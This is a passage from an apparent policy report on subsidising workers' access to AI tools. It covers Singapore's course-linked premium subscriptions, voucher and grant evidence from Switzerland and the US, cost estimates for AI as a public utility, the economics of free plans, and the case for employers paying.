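Since 16 September 2026 the scheme has also supplied AI tools. Citizens aged 18 and over who attend one of more than 200 selected AI courses get a free premium AI subscription for six months (Tan, 2026, *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre*). They can choose from several products, including ChatGPT Plus and the agent Manus AI (Oh, 2026, *New skills agency opens one-stop career hub*). Tan See Leng, the manpower minister, told Parliament in March that "true fluency in AI comes from consistent use" (Malay Mail, 2026). The subscription is worth about $120 to $150 at the price of a standard business seat, which is $20 to $25 a month.

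Singapore's combination of a course and an AI subscription is unusual, since most training grants don't include a tool to practise on. But the subscriptions are for individuals and don't connect to an employer's files as a business plan can. A worker whose employer bans outside AI tools could use the subscription only at home. The offer also excludes the foreign workers who do much of the country's low-paid work.

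Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Complimentary Subscription to Premium AI Tools* (2026) records that Fadli Fawzi, an opposition member of parliament, asked how the government would judge whether the scheme had met its workforce objectives. According to Human Resources Online, the ministry plans to look at how many people take up the subscriptions, how they use them, and whether they continue after the six months. It may also survey users about their confidence in using AI at work. None of these measures will show what the scheme caused, because people who sign up for an AI course are keener than average and some would have bought a subscription anyway.

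Singapore also pays for the time some workers spend studying. Temasek Polytechnic lists an allowance of half of average income, up to S$3,000 a month, for citizens aged 40 and over who study full-time on an approved long course. Those who study part-time while working can get S$300 a month. Lower-paid workers aged 30 and over get extra help on substantial courses. A two-day AI course doesn't qualify as a long programme, so Singapore pays for the tool and the course, while the worker or the employer bears the cost of the time.

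Trade unions could also pay for access. *21 UTAP-Approved AI Tools You Can Subscribe to With NTUC Subsidy* (Farid, 2026), written for a company that sells courses, reports that Singapore's union federation refunds members half the cost of approved AI subscriptions, up to $250 a year for members under 40 and $500 for older members. Members must first complete an approved AI course.

### Evidence from vouchers and American grants

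The strongest evidence on grants to workers comes from a Swiss experiment that gave adult education vouchers to about 2,400 randomly chosen people. *The impact of an adult education voucher program* (Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues, 2012) found no significant average effect on earnings or employment a year later. People with little education seemed to gain most from the courses but were the least likely to use the voucher. A scheme open to everyone may therefore mostly reach people who would have studied anyway, unless somebody recruits the others.

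In the United States, a 2025 law extended Pell Grants, the main federal grants for students from low-income families, to job-related programmes of 8 to 15 weeks, starting in July 2026. A programme must last at least 150 hours, so a receptionist couldn't get a grant for two days of instruction in an AI assistant, though a longer office-skills course that includes AI could qualify. Unemployed people can receive the grants, but the grants don't replace wages, and in the Jobs for the Future survey more people named lack of time than cost as the obstacle to learning about AI.

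Community colleges have also received $265 million in federal training grants since 2021, according to *AI and the Future of Workforce Training* (Oschinski, Crawford and Wu, 2024). That is less than $2 per American worker over more than three years.

### Should the tools be a public utility?

Singapore buys private AI subscriptions for a limited time. A more ambitious government could treat AI augmentation like water or electricity, a service available to everyone at a regulated price or for free.

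In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make part of the economic case for a utility, although they call for broad access instead. They argue that as AI gets cheaper, people who can check its work will become the scarce resource, and that automating junior jobs will leave fewer such people, much as it erodes skill in Ide's model. They therefore want governments to speed up access to augmentation and to practice on simulated tasks, and they expect low running costs to make universal access affordable.

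Whether a government could afford to pay for workers' access depends on the model. Suppose it gave each of Britain's roughly 34 million workers the equivalent of one sample coding session, as priced earlier, on each of 230 working days a year. At list prices, this would cost about $100 million a year with GPT-6 Luna and nearly $10 billion with GPT-6 Astra. A basic assistant for everybody is cheap by the standards of public spending, but equal access to the strongest agents would be expensive because they can use a thousand times as much computing as that session.

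The comparison with water is also imperfect. Governments usually regulate utilities because one network serves a whole area and customers can't go elsewhere, but several AI companies compete for the same users. A public service would do little for workers who lack the permission, training or time to use it. It would help freelancers, unemployed people and staff of small firms most, because they can decide for themselves to use it or their employers don't object.

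### Free plans from AI companies

Free plans already provide something close to a universal basic service, because people can use the same version without applying for it and whether or not they have a job. But free plans leave out features that workers need to practise handing over a whole task, such as the strongest models and connections to workplace software. Someone who has only used a free plan may therefore be well prepared to draft an email with AI but poorly prepared for a job that involves directing agents.

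The cost of computing helps explain why companies offer free plans and why they limit them. Suppose a free user sends ten messages a day, each using 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At GPT-6 Luna's list price, that costs about $1.30 a year, so a company could cover the cost of all such users if one in 190 paid $20 a month. GPT-6 Astra costs a hundred times as much per token, so the same use would cost about $130 a year, and more than half of the users would have to pay.

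Companies also gain indirectly from free plans. Free users' conversations can help to train later models, and people who learn to use an assistant at home may ask for it at work. These gains give companies a reason to keep free plans useful, but not good enough for a full day's work. A company can also tighten the limits when computing is scarce or it needs more paying customers, which makes free plans unreliable for a job search or a public training programme.

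### The case for leaving payment to employers

An employer knows which tasks its staff do and can connect a tool to its files, and only the employer can let workers practise on real work. Most standard tools quickly recover their cost, so governments that subsidise them risk paying for licences that firms would have bought a year later.

Falling prices strengthen the argument. Catalini and colleagues expect the price of any work that AI can measurably do to fall towards the cost of the computing. If so, a tool worth buying only for a well-paid engineer this year may be worth buying for a clerk in a few years, without any public scheme. But employers' total bills may not fall, because staff give better agents larger jobs. The firms that capped employees' use in 2026 did so even though many cheap models were available.

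Public money can also go into skills that soon lose their value. Oschinski and colleagues state in their summary that technical skills become outdated in less than five years on average, though they attribute this in the main text to "some scholars", who put it at two and a half years in some fields. The $2,000 bookkeeping course that adds $6,000 a year would still return $15,000 over two and a half years. But a course at the same price that adds $600 a year would return $3,000 over five years and only $1,500 over two and a half. Lessons on one product's menus are likely to fall short like this, while learning to check an agent's work should stay useful for longer.

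A single grant is a poor substitute for an employer when skills go out of date quickly. A worker who needs a few hours of practice every time the tools change will need them year after year, but most public schemes pay for a course only once. Cheaper tools do not reduce the time it takes to learn them, and a courier or a jobseeker has nobody to pay for that time.
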